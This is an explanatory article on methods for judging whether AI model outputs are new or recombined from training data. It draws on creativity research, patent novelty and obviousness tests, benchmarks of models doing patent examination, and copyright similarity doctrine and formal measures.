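# Measuring Whether AI Outputs Are New or Recombined from Training Data

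## What "new" and "recombined" mean for a model's output

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images, computer code, molecules and mathematical proofs from very large collections of existing examples, called training corpora. Because these corpora are so large, almost any impressive output raises the question of whether it is new or was already in the model's corpus. The answer matters to courts because copying can infringe copyright, to patent offices because they protect only new inventions, and to scientists because they want to know whether a model has made a discovery or repeated one.

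A model's output can range from a word-for-word copy, through a rewording or an assembly of known parts, to something containing a part that nobody had before. Several fields have methods for telling these cases apart, but the methods often disagree about the same output. Much of the disagreement arises because an output is new only relative to some body of earlier work. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, reviewed 37 publications on measuring the novelty of research papers and found no method, apart from peer review, that all disciplines recognise. They point out that nobody has a knowledge base covering every discipline and period, so almost every measure captures only how new a paper is within some local context.

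### New compared with what

A model's output can be new relative to three bodies of earlier work. The first is the training corpus, which includes only material added up to a date called the training cutoff. The second is the published record, everything made public before a given date, whether or not the model trained on it. The third is what the person judging the output already knows.

Suppose a gardening journal reports that coffee grounds spread around lettuce keep slugs away, and a model then gives the same advice. If the article is in the training corpus, the advice is new only to a judge who hasn't read the journal. If the article came out after the training cutoff, and nothing like it came out before, the advice is new relative to the corpus but not to the published record. Conversely, if the corpus includes private or licensed text, a model may copy a passage from it that the public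 has never seen.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) drew a similar distinction for people in *Computer Models of Creativity*. A P-creative (psychologically creative) idea is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An H-creative (historically creative) idea is also new to everyone else. An output that is missing from the corpus but present in the published record is roughly P-creative. The match is only rough because a model may have trained on a document, retained nothing of it and later produced the same idea independently. Originality in copyright law requires that an author created a work independently, but not that the work is new.

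### Wording, meaning, claim, technique

After choosing the body of earlier work, an evaluator must still decide whether to compare wording, meaning, claims or technique. Wording is the exact sequence of words. Meaning is what a passage conveys as a whole, and two passages can be more or less close in meaning. A claim is a single assertion, such as that coffee grounds repel slugs, and another document either makes that assertion or doesn't. Technique is the method used to reach or support the claim.

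An output can be new at one of these levels and old at another. Here are three things a model might write, each set against the gardening article:

| Model's output | Wording | Meaning | Claim | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lettuce loses fewer leaves to slugs when gardeners ring it with spent coffee", supported by the same slug count | new | old | old | old |
| "Coffee grounds spread around strawberries keep snails away", supported by a snail count | partly old | close | new | old |
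| The journal's own sentence, supported by film of slugs turning back from caffeine-soaked paper | old | old | old | new |

Someone checking for plagiarism would worry about the third output, and a slug researcher might find it the most interesting of the three.

### How a program makes the comparison

The simplest automatic comparison counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (or of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). The journal's sentence has eight words and therefore six 3-grams, from "coffee grounds spread" to "keep slugs away". The snail sentence shares two of the six. The reworded slug sentence shares none, although it makes the journal's claim. The n-gram count therefore ranks these two outputs in the wrong order if the aim is to compare claims.

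Embeddings deal with rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that makes it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them as if each were an arrow:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the journal's sentence is (3, 4) and the reworded one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A sentence about train timetables at (−4, 3) would have a similarity of (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 with the journal's sentence.

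Comparing an output with billions of documents one at a time is slow, so most methods begin with retrieval, which means searching a collection for the items closest to a query. The collection a method searches or scores against is its reference pool. If the gardening journal is not in the pool, even the best scoring method will miss the match.

A method can make two kinds of error. A miss is an old output that the method classifies as new, as the 3-gram count does with the reworded slug sentence. A false alarm is a new output that the method classifies as old. An embedding method could easily make this error with the snail sentence, because sentences about coffee grounds and garden pests tend to have similar embeddings whatever they assert. "Coffee grounds attract slugs" would probably have a similar embedding too. Moving the threshold for counting two texts as "the same" reduces one error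 but increases the other.

Contamination is a related problem in which the training corpus contained the answer to a test question, or much of it. A model that correctly names the pests coffee grounds repel may have reasoned from caffeine's effect on molluscs, or it may have trained on the article.

### Recombination, in people and in models

Recombination is a new arrangement of parts that already existed. Boden calls it combinational creativity, one of three routes to new ideas, and defines it as making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules allow but nobody had yet reached. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. For example, chemists once took organic molecules to be strings of carbon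 atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring allowed chemists to conceive of a whole new class of molecules.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) builds a reasoning method for language models on Boden's scheme and restates her three types as operations. Combining changes where the structure of a solution comes from, exploring changes the candidate solution while the rules stay fixed, and transforming changes which solutions are admissible. Boden concedes that no clear line divides exploring from transforming, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, and that someone has to judge whether a change is superficial. She thinks most of what Mozart, or Crick and Watson, did was exploration.

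It would be a mistake, then, to treat recombination as the mark of a machine. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, measured how much of human invention consists of it, using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with one or more technology codes, from a list of about 161,000, that name the capabilities responsible for its novelty. Youn and colleagues explain their counting with five imaginary patents coded {A}, {A, B}, {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {E}. These contain five codes and four distinct sets of codes, and only the third patent repeats a set that was already there. (A lone code counts as a set of one.)

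In the real records, 77% of patents carried at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% reused an existing combination. These shares barely changed in two centuries, but new codes became rare after about 1870. Important inventions did not need to combine distant technologies. For example, 20 of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA came from a single class of technology.

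These figures are the best available baseline for human inventors, but they depend on the patent office's codes. A new technique that fits under an old code isn't counted as a new part. When the patent office creates a code, it also reclassifies earlier patents that fit it, which moves the code's apparent first use back in time and may exaggerate the slowdown after 1870. Youn and colleagues also state that their data don't measure how good any invention was.

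### The copying argument

One of two blanket arguments that would make this measurement pointless is that a model trained to predict its data can only reproduce that data, so none of its outputs are new.

For one kind of model this is very nearly a theorem. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, trains on images to which its makers have added noise, and learns to turn noise back into images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin from what a perfect learner would do. Given a noisy image $x$ and training images $x_i$, the ideal direction in which to move $x$ (its "score") is

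$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i-x\right)W_t(x_i\mid x)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases, and $W_t(x_i\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ started out as training image $x_i$. Each term pulls $x$ towards one training image. As $x$ gets closer to an image, that image becomes more probable as its origin and pulls harder, so the process ends exactly on a training image. A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images.

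A diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly would only reproduce training images. Real models don't fit it perfectly, and Kamb and Ganguli worked out how convolutional ones fall short. In a convolutional network, the output at each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the image. Under those two constraints, the best the network can do is pull each patch towards some training patch, and distant patches can be pulled towards patches from different training images. The result is a mosaic, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches. The theory predicted the outputs of trained networks image by image, with a median r² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of 0.94 to 0.96 across four sets of images. The fit was weaker, about 0.77 on one of those sets, for networks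 with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect each other.

The small image models therefore copy patches from their training images but combine them into new pictures. Language models work differently, and the evidence for text is more abstract. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider an adversary who lists, one by one, the strings of an unknown language from a countable list of candidates. They prove that some algorithm will, after finitely many examples, produce only valid strings that the adversary has not yet shown, even where earlier theorems show that no algorithm could identify the language. Examples alone are thus enough to generate valid new strings. The proof doesn't establish how many examples the algorithm needs or whether the strings are worth reading.

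In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting text is more than copying people, though he granted that it looks that way. He said that to predict text well, a model has to capture what produced it, including the writer's thoughts. One could then ask the model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people.

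A less speculative version of this reply is that training corpora include writing by many people who had new ideas, and their papers, notebooks and arguments record how they got from known results to new ones. A model that has learned to continue such text has learned something about how to do this. The main question is whether it can do so when no one has yet written down the result.

Recent results in mathematics refute the belief that a model's outputs can never go beyond the published record. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of manuscripts on other problems among the AI results of a few months. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. There was no earlier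 proof to copy. These results don't show what a model can do when trained only to predict text, because these models also train by reinforcement learning, which rewards success.

It is much less clear how new the Riemann proof's technique is. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read it through. Nobody yet knows whether it relies on an unfamiliar idea or on an enormous arrangement of familiar ones. Human experts have unpacked another AI proof, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026), so its technique can at least be examined. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that proofs of this kind give people no understanding. Their objection concerns the proof's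 value to mathematicians, and the proof could still be new even if they are right.

### The emptiness argument

The other blanket argument is that models recombine but so does everyone else, which would leave nothing to measure. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites an analysis of 100 great discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could be described as a combination. He extends this to ideas that Boden would call transformational, such as special relativity.

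Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Most combinations are worthless, but some are creative, and Simonton scores a combination's creativity as $c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$. Here $p$ is how readily the combination comes to mind at the outset, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how far its usefulness was known beforehand. An idea with $p=0.2$, $u=0.8$ and $v=0.5$ scores 0.32. A perpetual motion machine scores zero however ingenious it is, because $u$ is zero. Boden argued in 2009 that computers can produce new combinations endlessly, but that it is hard to get many worth having. She blamed their lack of a person's stock of associations, a reason that has weakened now that language models train on so much of what people have written.

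The patent figures are also evidence against the argument that recombination makes the question of newness empty. Nearly all patents are built from existing parts, yet 60% brought a new set of codes and 40% did not, so recombined works can still differ in whether their combination is new. Some of the measures that Zhao and Zhang review also score papers by how unusual their combinations are.

Both arguments depend on leaving the level of comparison unstated. Every English sentence rearranges the same 26 letters, but nobody concludes that every English sentence is old. The copying argument goes from a fact about small pieces, such as patches or tokens, to a conclusion about whole ideas. The emptiness argument rests on the assumption that if the parts are old, it doesn't matter whether anyone has combined them before. In the snail sentence, the grounds and the counting method come from the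 journal, but the claim about snails does not. We can look up whether another gardener has already published that claim.

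## The patent examiner's test: one earlier document, then an obvious combination

US patent examiners use two tests to compare an invention with earlier publications. Under section 102 of the patent statute (title 35 of the United States Code), an invention fails if one earlier document discloses all of it, which lawyers call anticipation. Under section 103, it fails if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious from what was already public, even if no single document contains it.

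### Elements, date and search

A patent claim is not a single assertion, which is what "claim" meant in the previous section. It is a sentence that defines an invention as a combination of features, called elements, and the examiner begins by splitting it up. Suppose a language model proposes a way to find leaks in buried water mains, and an engineer applies for a patent on it. The claim has four elements:

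1. record sound with sensors at two points on the pipe;
2. record background noise with a separate microphone and subtract it from both recordings;
3. measure the delay between the two cleaned recordings;
4. calculate the leak's position from the delay.

(The hiss of a leak reaches the nearer sensor first, so the delay gives away the position.)

Next the examiner determines the effective filing date. *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, defines this as the day the applicant filed or, if earlier, the filing date of a previous application on which the applicant can rely. When the inventor had the idea doesn't matter. Prior art includes anything available to the public anywhere in the world before the effective filing date, whether in a patent, a printed publication, a product on sale or some other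 form. The inventor's own disclosures in the year before that date don't count. A US application that somebody else filed earlier does count, even if the office published it only later, so the prior art can include a document that the inventor had no way of reading.

When searching, the examiner gives the claim's words their broadest reasonable meaning, so a vague claim matches more prior art than a precise one.

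### Anticipation: every element in one document

Suppose the search finds two papers. In Paper A, water engineers locate leaks with two sensors and complain that traffic noise spoils their recordings. In Paper B, hospital engineers clean up recordings of heartbeats by subtracting the noise of the ward, which they pick up with a second microphone. The examiner sets the elements against the documents in a claim chart:

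| Element | Paper A: leaks | Paper B: heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors at two points on the pipe | yes | no |
| Separate microphone, noise subtracted | no | yes |
| Delay between the recordings | yes | no |
| Position from the delay | yes | no |

Neither column is complete, so neither paper anticipates the claim. A document anticipates a claim only if it discloses every element, explicitly or inherently, arranged as in the claim, and enables a skilled reader to make the invention without undue experimentation.

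However, the earlier document doesn't have to use the same terminology as the claim, according to the passage of the manual that BlueIron IP, a patent consultancy, reproduces. An earlier document can anticipate a chemical compound without naming any use for it, and one specific example is enough to anticipate a broad claim. A document can also anticipate a feature that its writer didn't know about. In a training example from the USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), the claim calls for enough of the drug indomethacin to inhibit the body's synthesis of prostaglandins. An earlier document, Martinez, describes using indomethacin to treat inflammation, and a second one, Henley, shows that the drug reduces inflammation by inhibiting that synthesis. Martinez anticipates the claim by itself, because Henley only explains how Martinez's dose already worked.

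Anticipation therefore catches a reworded copy as surely as a verbatim one, unlike the n-gram count in the previous section. But the test is easy to pass with a small difference, as the leak method does because of one microphone.

### Obviousness: what the skilled person would have expected

The obviousness test goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). An examiner must establish the scope and content of the prior art, the differences between it and the claim, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. The examiner must also weigh any objective evidence, such as commercial success, a long-unmet need, others' failed attempts, or unexpected results.

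The person of ordinary skill is a legal fiction, presumed to know all the relevant prior art but to have only ordinary ability. Before 2007, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, tended to find a combination obvious only if something in the prior art taught, suggested or motivated it. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Circuit had applied this test too rigidly. Under the ruling, the skilled person has ordinary creativity and common sense, and the examiner should ask whether the invention does more than use known parts for their usual functions with predictable results.

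The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) turn the decision into seven sample rationales for a rejection:

- the invention combines known elements by known methods, with predictable results;
- it swaps one known element for another, with predictable results;
- it uses a known technique to improve similar devices in the same way;
- it applies a known technique to a known device that was ready for improvement, with predictable results;
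- it was "obvious to try", meaning that the inventor chose from a finite number of identified, predictable solutions with a reasonable expectation of success;
- work in one field prompted a predictable variation in the same field or another, because of design incentives or market forces;
- some teaching, suggestion or motivation in the prior art would have led the skilled person to the combination.

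The leak method looks vulnerable under several of these. Paper A describes a method with a known defect, Paper B describes a known fix for that kind of defect, and the microphone does the same job on pipes as it did on hearts. For an obviousness rejection (though not for anticipation), a document must come from the inventor's field or be reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Paper B probably qualifies because the problem here is noise in a recording, although the applicant might object that a water engineer has no reason to read cardiology papers. The examiner must still explain why the combination is obvious, because merely stating that it is will not support a rejection.

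The applicant can reply with evidence of an unexpected result. Suppose the subtraction also lets the method find leaks in plastic pipes, which nobody had managed and Papers A and B gave no reason to expect. The same four elements, charted against the same two papers, could then be patentable.

This makes obviousness the closest thing in law to a test for "merely recombined". An invention can be patented even if its parts are old, since almost all inventions have old parts. Section 103 also provides that the manner of making an invention cannot count against it, so a lucky guess or a machine's exhaustive search has the same standing as an insight. A combination is obvious if the skilled person had a reason to make it and could predict how it would turn out. Simonton's creativity score uses similar criteria, because it falls when a combination comes readily to mind and when people already knew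 that it would be useful. Youn and colleagues' count of new combinations of patent codes treats predictable and surprising combinations alike.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the expectations of somebody who doesn't exist.

### The European version: could and would

European examiners use a more regimented procedure called the problem-solution approach. As the EPO's *Inventive step* describes it, an examiner at the European Patent Office (EPO) finds the closest prior art, works out what technical effect the invention achieves by comparison, defines the technical problem as that of achieving this effect, and then asks whether the solution would have been obvious. ("Inventive step" is the European term for non-obviousness.)

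Paper A is the closest prior art for the leak method. The claim adds the separate microphone, which lets the method work beside a busy road. The problem is then how to locate leaks reliably despite background noise.

At the last stage, under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, the combination is obvious only if something in the prior art would have prompted the skilled person to add the microphone in the expectation of some improvement. It isn't enough that they could have added it. The traffic problem described in Paper A is such a prompt, though an implicit one would also be enough. If Paper A had reported clean recordings from a quiet village, the engineer could still have borrowed the hospital's microphone but would have had little reason to. US examiners also have to identify a reason for the combination, but since *KSR* they have had more freedom to find it in common sense or market pressures.

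### Hindsight

An examiner reads the invention first and looks for its parts afterwards. Thousands of papers may describe ways to remove noise from recordings, and the examiner picked the one about heartbeats because the claim had already mentioned a separate microphone. The combination seems natural with the two papers side by side, but it may not have seemed so to an engineer who had only Paper A and needed to remove street noise.

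The effective filing date is one safeguard, because it keeps later knowledge out of the pool. The Federal Circuit has also told decision-makers to forget what they have learned about the invention and "cast the mind back" to the relevant time, which it admitted was difficult. In Europe, the examiner must word the problem without pointing towards the solution. "How can a second microphone remove traffic noise?" would break this rule because it tells the skilled person the answer.

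In *KSR*, however, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Circuit had worried too much about hindsight and had adopted rules that kept common sense out of the inquiry. Some scholars think the ruling made hindsight more likely, because a judge who already knows the invention can easily mistake it for common sense. In the previous section's terms, hindsight produces false alarms, because it makes new combinations look old. A poor search has the opposite effect and produces misses.

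### Applying the test to a model's output

The procedure doesn't depend on the inventor being human, so one can also use it on a method, a molecule or a research idea from a model. Researchers have built automatic versions for scientific ideas, which compare an idea's claims with papers. But a patent examiner's criteria may not suit the question of whether a model's output is new or recombined from its training data.

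Patent law compares an invention with the published record, but an evaluator testing whether the model went beyond its training should use the training corpus as the prior art. If a Hungarian waterworks had described all four steps in a leaflet in its public library, the leaflet would anticipate the leak method under patent law, but the model could still have worked out the method on its own.

The prior art date also has to change. For a model without web access, the natural date is the training cutoff. If Paper B came out after the cutoff but before the filing date, the method might be legally obvious, but the model would have had to get the idea of the microphone from somewhere else. For a model that can search the web, the date is the day of the output.

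The test still needs a stand-in for the skilled person. An evaluator can ask human experts how surprising an output is, as several studies of research ideas do. But the experts know a good deal that came after the cutoff and, like examiners, they see the answer before judging whether it was obvious. The evaluator can instead use a language model as the skilled person.

### An archived model as the skilled person

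A model whose parameters no longer change suits this job because its knowledge stops at a known point. Internet and Technology Law, a law blog, considers whether a model frozen before the relevant date could show that an invention was obvious. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) reviews proposals for adapting the skilled person to AI. Under one proposal, the USPTO would keep its own generative models, indexed by month, year or even day. An examiner would ask the model for the right date and treat its answer as what a practitioner with a commercial chatbot could have got.

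*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, an article by four German patent attorneys (Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues), describes how this would work in Europe. Its example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which anyone can download and keep. For an application made after that release, the examiner would derive the technical problem in the usual way and then give it to Llama 2. If the model produced the claimed solution, that would be evidence of obviousness.

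In two decisions, T 1193/23 and T 206/22, the EPO's appeal boards held that a chatbot's answers don't represent the skilled person's understanding, because the answers depend on context, rest on unknown training data and don't reflect knowledge at the relevant date. An archived model resolves only the objection about dates. According to Gierse and colleagues, the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI.

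A harder difficulty is that language models give different answers on different runs. Suppose that an archived model, given Paper A and the noise problem, proposes a separate microphone in 1% of runs. The chance that it does so at least once in 300 runs is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

If a single matching output were enough to prove obviousness, a rival could defeat most patents by running the model for longer. Patent law would need rules about how often a match must appear, which prompt and settings to use, and who runs the test, and it has none of these. The model's randomness is less of a problem for measuring newness, because the frequency of a match is informative. A combination that an older model proposes in 70% of runs was more predictable to that model than one it proposes in none of 10,000 runs.

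The older model in that measurement should not be closely related to the model under test, since a high frequency might then show only that the two share the same tendencies. Gierse and colleagues also point out a paradox in having the evaluator write the problem, because the older model then receives a question that someone could formulate only after seeing the invention. Careful wording keeps the solution out of the question, but sometimes the inventive part was to ask the question at all. If nobody had noticed that noise limited leak detection, telling the older model to deal with the noise would give away much of the invention.

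### Does a stronger skilled person make everything obvious?

Perhaps the most common objection to assuming the skilled person has AI is that nothing would be patentable any more. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, argues that generative AI threatens the patent system in this way, by greatly expanding what counts as ordinary skill. Mondaq's *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era* reports that the USPTO asked for public comments on the matter in April 2024. According to Ni, the drug company Amgen replied that a person with access to AI would have extraordinary, not ordinary, skill.

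The courts have already moved some way in this direction. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), the Federal Circuit accepted that the skilled person could apply machine learning as the earlier documents taught, beyond the exact uses they described. Ni thinks the decision fits with older law. In 2009 the same court held that reliable cloning and sequencing techniques had made once-unpredictable results in genetics predictable, and patents on biotechnology survived.

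"Everything" is too strong in any case. A model that lists the claimed solution among a thousand others does not make it obvious, because the skilled person still needs a reason to pick that one and an expectation that it will work. The "obvious to try" rationale applies only to a finite set of predictable options. The objection holds better for inventions that a widely available model readily produces from an ordinary prompt. Once most practitioners use such models, it is hard to see why producing those inventions should count as more than ordinary skill.

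Ni also describes a risk in the opposite direction. Drug companies keep their best models and data secret, and the skilled person knows only what is public. A molecule that a company's private system found easily may therefore look unexpected to the skilled person and receive a patent it doesn't deserve. Similarly, if an evaluator used an old public model to judge the output of a newer private one, the output would look surprising mainly because the old model was weak.

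### How well models do the examiner's job

Researchers can use patent offices' own files to test whether models can stand in for the examiner, and not just for the skilled person. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) assembled 8,143 US examination records from 2015 to 2024 and set models three tasks. They had to identify which of eight candidate documents the examiner had cited, find the relevant paragraph among five, and decide whether the claim was anticipated, obvious or allowable.

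Models from early 2025 were fairly good at picking paragraphs and poor at making the final decision. The best score for picking paragraphs was 63.3, against 27.1 for random guessing. On the final decision, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 45.4 when it reasoned before answering, against 32.3 for guessing, and most of the others did about as well as chance or worse. Some gave nearly the same verdict every time. GPT-4o favoured obviousness rejections when it answered directly and mostly allowed the claims when it reasoned first. The records may explain part of the difficulty. Lim and colleagues used a language model to extract the examiners' decisions. Experts who checked a sample found the extraction accurate for 92.5% of claims but disagreed with one another about a third of the claims.

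A model can also score well on such tests without judging novelty. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, collected 3,658 claims from European files. Half were original claims an examiner had rejected for lack of novelty, and half were the versions the office finally granted. They trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to tell the two apart from the text of the claim alone. Nobody can judge novelty without seeing the prior art, yet BERT was right 75.2% of the time, more often than any of the large models that could read the earlier patent. Applicants usually narrow a claim to get it through, and narrowed claims have a recognisable style, with more features and more words such as "wherein". BERT reached this score even after the researchers had balanced the claims for length and removed the reference numbers that applicants tend to add.

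To find out whether the large models were exploiting the same clues, Knappich and colleagues made an adversarial subset of 278 claims that BERT had got wrong, so BERT scores 0% on it by construction. The best large model did almost as well on the subset (67.5%) as on the full test (70.7%). When a smaller reasoning model wasn't shown the earlier patent, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.7%, close to chance. So these models do seem to compare the claim with the prior art, though not very well. Giving the smaller model the passages that the examiner had cited made no difference, which suggests that it struggled to judge the evidence rather than to find it.

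Working through claims element by element, as an examiner does, made the strongest model much better at identifying which features were new, but lowered its accuracy in judging whole claims from 69.1% to 63.3%.

In both of these tests the researchers supplied the relevant documents. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harder and more realistic test, PatEx-Bench. An agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) receives a US patent application and has to search about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, limited to those from before the filing date. It then writes an official decision. The benchmark has 1,000 such tasks, and the collection includes every document that the real examiners cited.

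The agents' verdicts mostly matched the examiners', with Qwen3.6-27B agreeing most often, at 87.6%. But it cited only 19.5% of the documents the examiners had relied on. Claude Opus 5, the strongest at searching, found 48.7% of them in its searches, opened 35.6% and used 32.4%. These document figures somewhat understate the agents' ability, because an agent may have found a different document that was just as damaging to the application. The agreement rates overstate it, because US examiners reject most applications at the first attempt, so an agent can often be right by rejecting without having found the reason.

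One good document is enough to justify a rejection, but a finding that something is new is only as reliable as the search behind it. The best agent's search missed more than half of what the examiners had found, so an agent can't conclude that a model's output is new just because its search found no match.

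## Copyright's tests: independent creation, access and similarity

Copyright depends on where a work came from. If a poet writes a poem without copying and it matches an older poem word for word, the new poem is lawful and has its own copyright. In patent law, by contrast, one earlier document can defeat a claim even if the inventor never saw it.

The example of the two poets appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), which set the American standard of originality. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its directory listings to Feist, a publisher of larger directories, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's book, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was not in doubt, but Rural lost because copyright protects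 only what is original, meaning that the author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Nobody creates a fact, and putting names in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Rural's effort in collecting the names didn't count.

EU copyright law requires a work to be its author's "own intellectual creation", which the Court of Justice takes to mean that the work reflects the author's free and creative choices. This standard, too, does not depend on whether similar works already existed.

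A copyright verdict can't settle whether a model's output is new. A poem written independently is legally original even if an identical one already exists, and Feist copied telephone listings without infringing copyright.

### Access, similarity and filtering

A copyright owner who sues must prove that the defendant copied the work. Direct evidence is rare, so courts usually accept proof that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. For a model, access mostly depends on whether the work was in the training corpus. Similarity is harder to assess because US courts use several tests, some of which rely on an ordinary observer's impression while others break the work into parts.

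The best-known test of the second type comes from *Computer Associates International, Inc., v. Altai, Inc* (1992), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A programmer had left Computer Associates for its rival Altai, taking the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let one program run on several operating systems. About 30% of Altai's equivalent, OSCAR, came from that code. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked the stolen code away, kept the programmer off the rewrite and gave eight others a description of what the component had to do. They rewrote it in six months. Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for the first version, but Computer Associates argued that the new one still copied ADAPTER's structure.

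The court assumed that Altai had access and looked only at similarity. The part of the opinion that Digital Law Online reproduces lays out three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the older program at several levels, from its individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove the ideas, anything that efficiency or compatibility dictated, standard practice, and material in the public domain.
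3. **Comparison.** Check whether the newer program copied any of what remains, and how important the copied part was to the older program.

Filtration is the most important step. If there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression "merges" with the idea and anyone may use it. Filtration also removes stock elements. In an earlier case about the Hindenburg disaster, the same court had ruled that German beer halls were standard in any story set in that time and place. After filtration, the rewritten OSCAR had no protected similarity to ADAPTER, and Altai won on that version.

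The court also reasoned that a match between two efficient solutions is weak evidence of copying. Programmers all aim for efficiency, and a given task may have only a few efficient solutions, so two people working separately may well arrive at the same one. The same must be true when two mathematical proofs share a step that the theorem's statement more or less forces.

No formula separates ideas from expression. The court quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1930 remark that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary "and nobody ever can".

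### How much did the earlier work help?

Even after perfect filtration, a court has to judge how much copying is too much. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, propose measuring it by the length of computer programs. Let $w$ be the earlier work and $y$ the later one. The owner of $w$ writes the cheapest program $P$ that can produce $y$ with $w$ available to it. The defendant writes the cheapest program $R$ that can produce $y$ without the protected parts of $w$. Both programs get the background $b$ free of charge, which includes facts, ideas, public-domain works and anything else that both sides agree is unprotected. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm (base 2) of its running time $t$:

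$$\text{cost}=\text{length}+\lceil\log_2 t\rceil$$

The amount copied is then

$$\text{cost}(R\mid b)-\text{cost}(P\mid b,w)$$

Suppose a long poem shares nine tenths of its lines with an earlier one. A program that writes it out from scratch might take 5,000 bits, while one that copies the shared lines and adds the rest might take 600. If each program runs for about a million (2^20) steps, its running time adds 20 bits, and the difference is 5,020 − 620 = 4,400 bits. Translating the poem or shuffling its lines wouldn't reduce this difference much, because a short program can do either.

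The measure includes a penalty for running time because a very short program could otherwise produce the right text by trying every possible one. Searching through 2^4,000 texts adds about 4,000 bits.

Scheffler and colleagues treat Rural's listings in the telephone case as background available to both programs. Each program must still specify which listings Feist chose, and access to Rural's book doesn't shorten that list. The difference between the programs' lengths is close to zero, consistent with the ruling that Feist did not infringe.

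The measure agreed with the courts in all the cases analysed, but this is weaker support than it sounds. For *Altai*, the two programs scored about the same because the court had already found that nothing protected was similar. The analyses of a bookkeeping manual and a jewelled bee also take their key assumption from the ruling. The parties and the court must still decide what belongs in the background, which requires most of the judgement. They also have to watch for tricks. For example, a defendant could split the original work into two strings that each look random but together reproduce it, then ask to have both admitted as background.

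No general method can find the shortest possible program, so in court each side would submit the best program it could find, and the judge would subtract one program's complexity from the other's. Scheffler and colleagues set no threshold for infringement.

### Comparing a model with one that never trained on the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, make a similar comparison between two models. One trained on a copyrighted work $C$. The other, the "safe" model, did not. The first model is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

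$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\cdot\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Adding this up over all outputs that are substantially similar to $C$ gives a limit on the chance of copying:

$$p(\text{copy of }C\mid x)\le 2^{k}\cdot\text{safe}_C(\text{copy of }C\mid x)$$

If $k$ is 10 bits and the safe model produces something like $C$ with probability 2^−40 (about one in a trillion), the real model does so with probability at most 2^10 × 2^−40 = 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

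The number $k$ has the same meaning as the difference in program length. Picking out an output takes 40 bits if its probability is 2^−40 and 30 bits if its probability is 2^−30, so training on the work has saved at most 10 bits.

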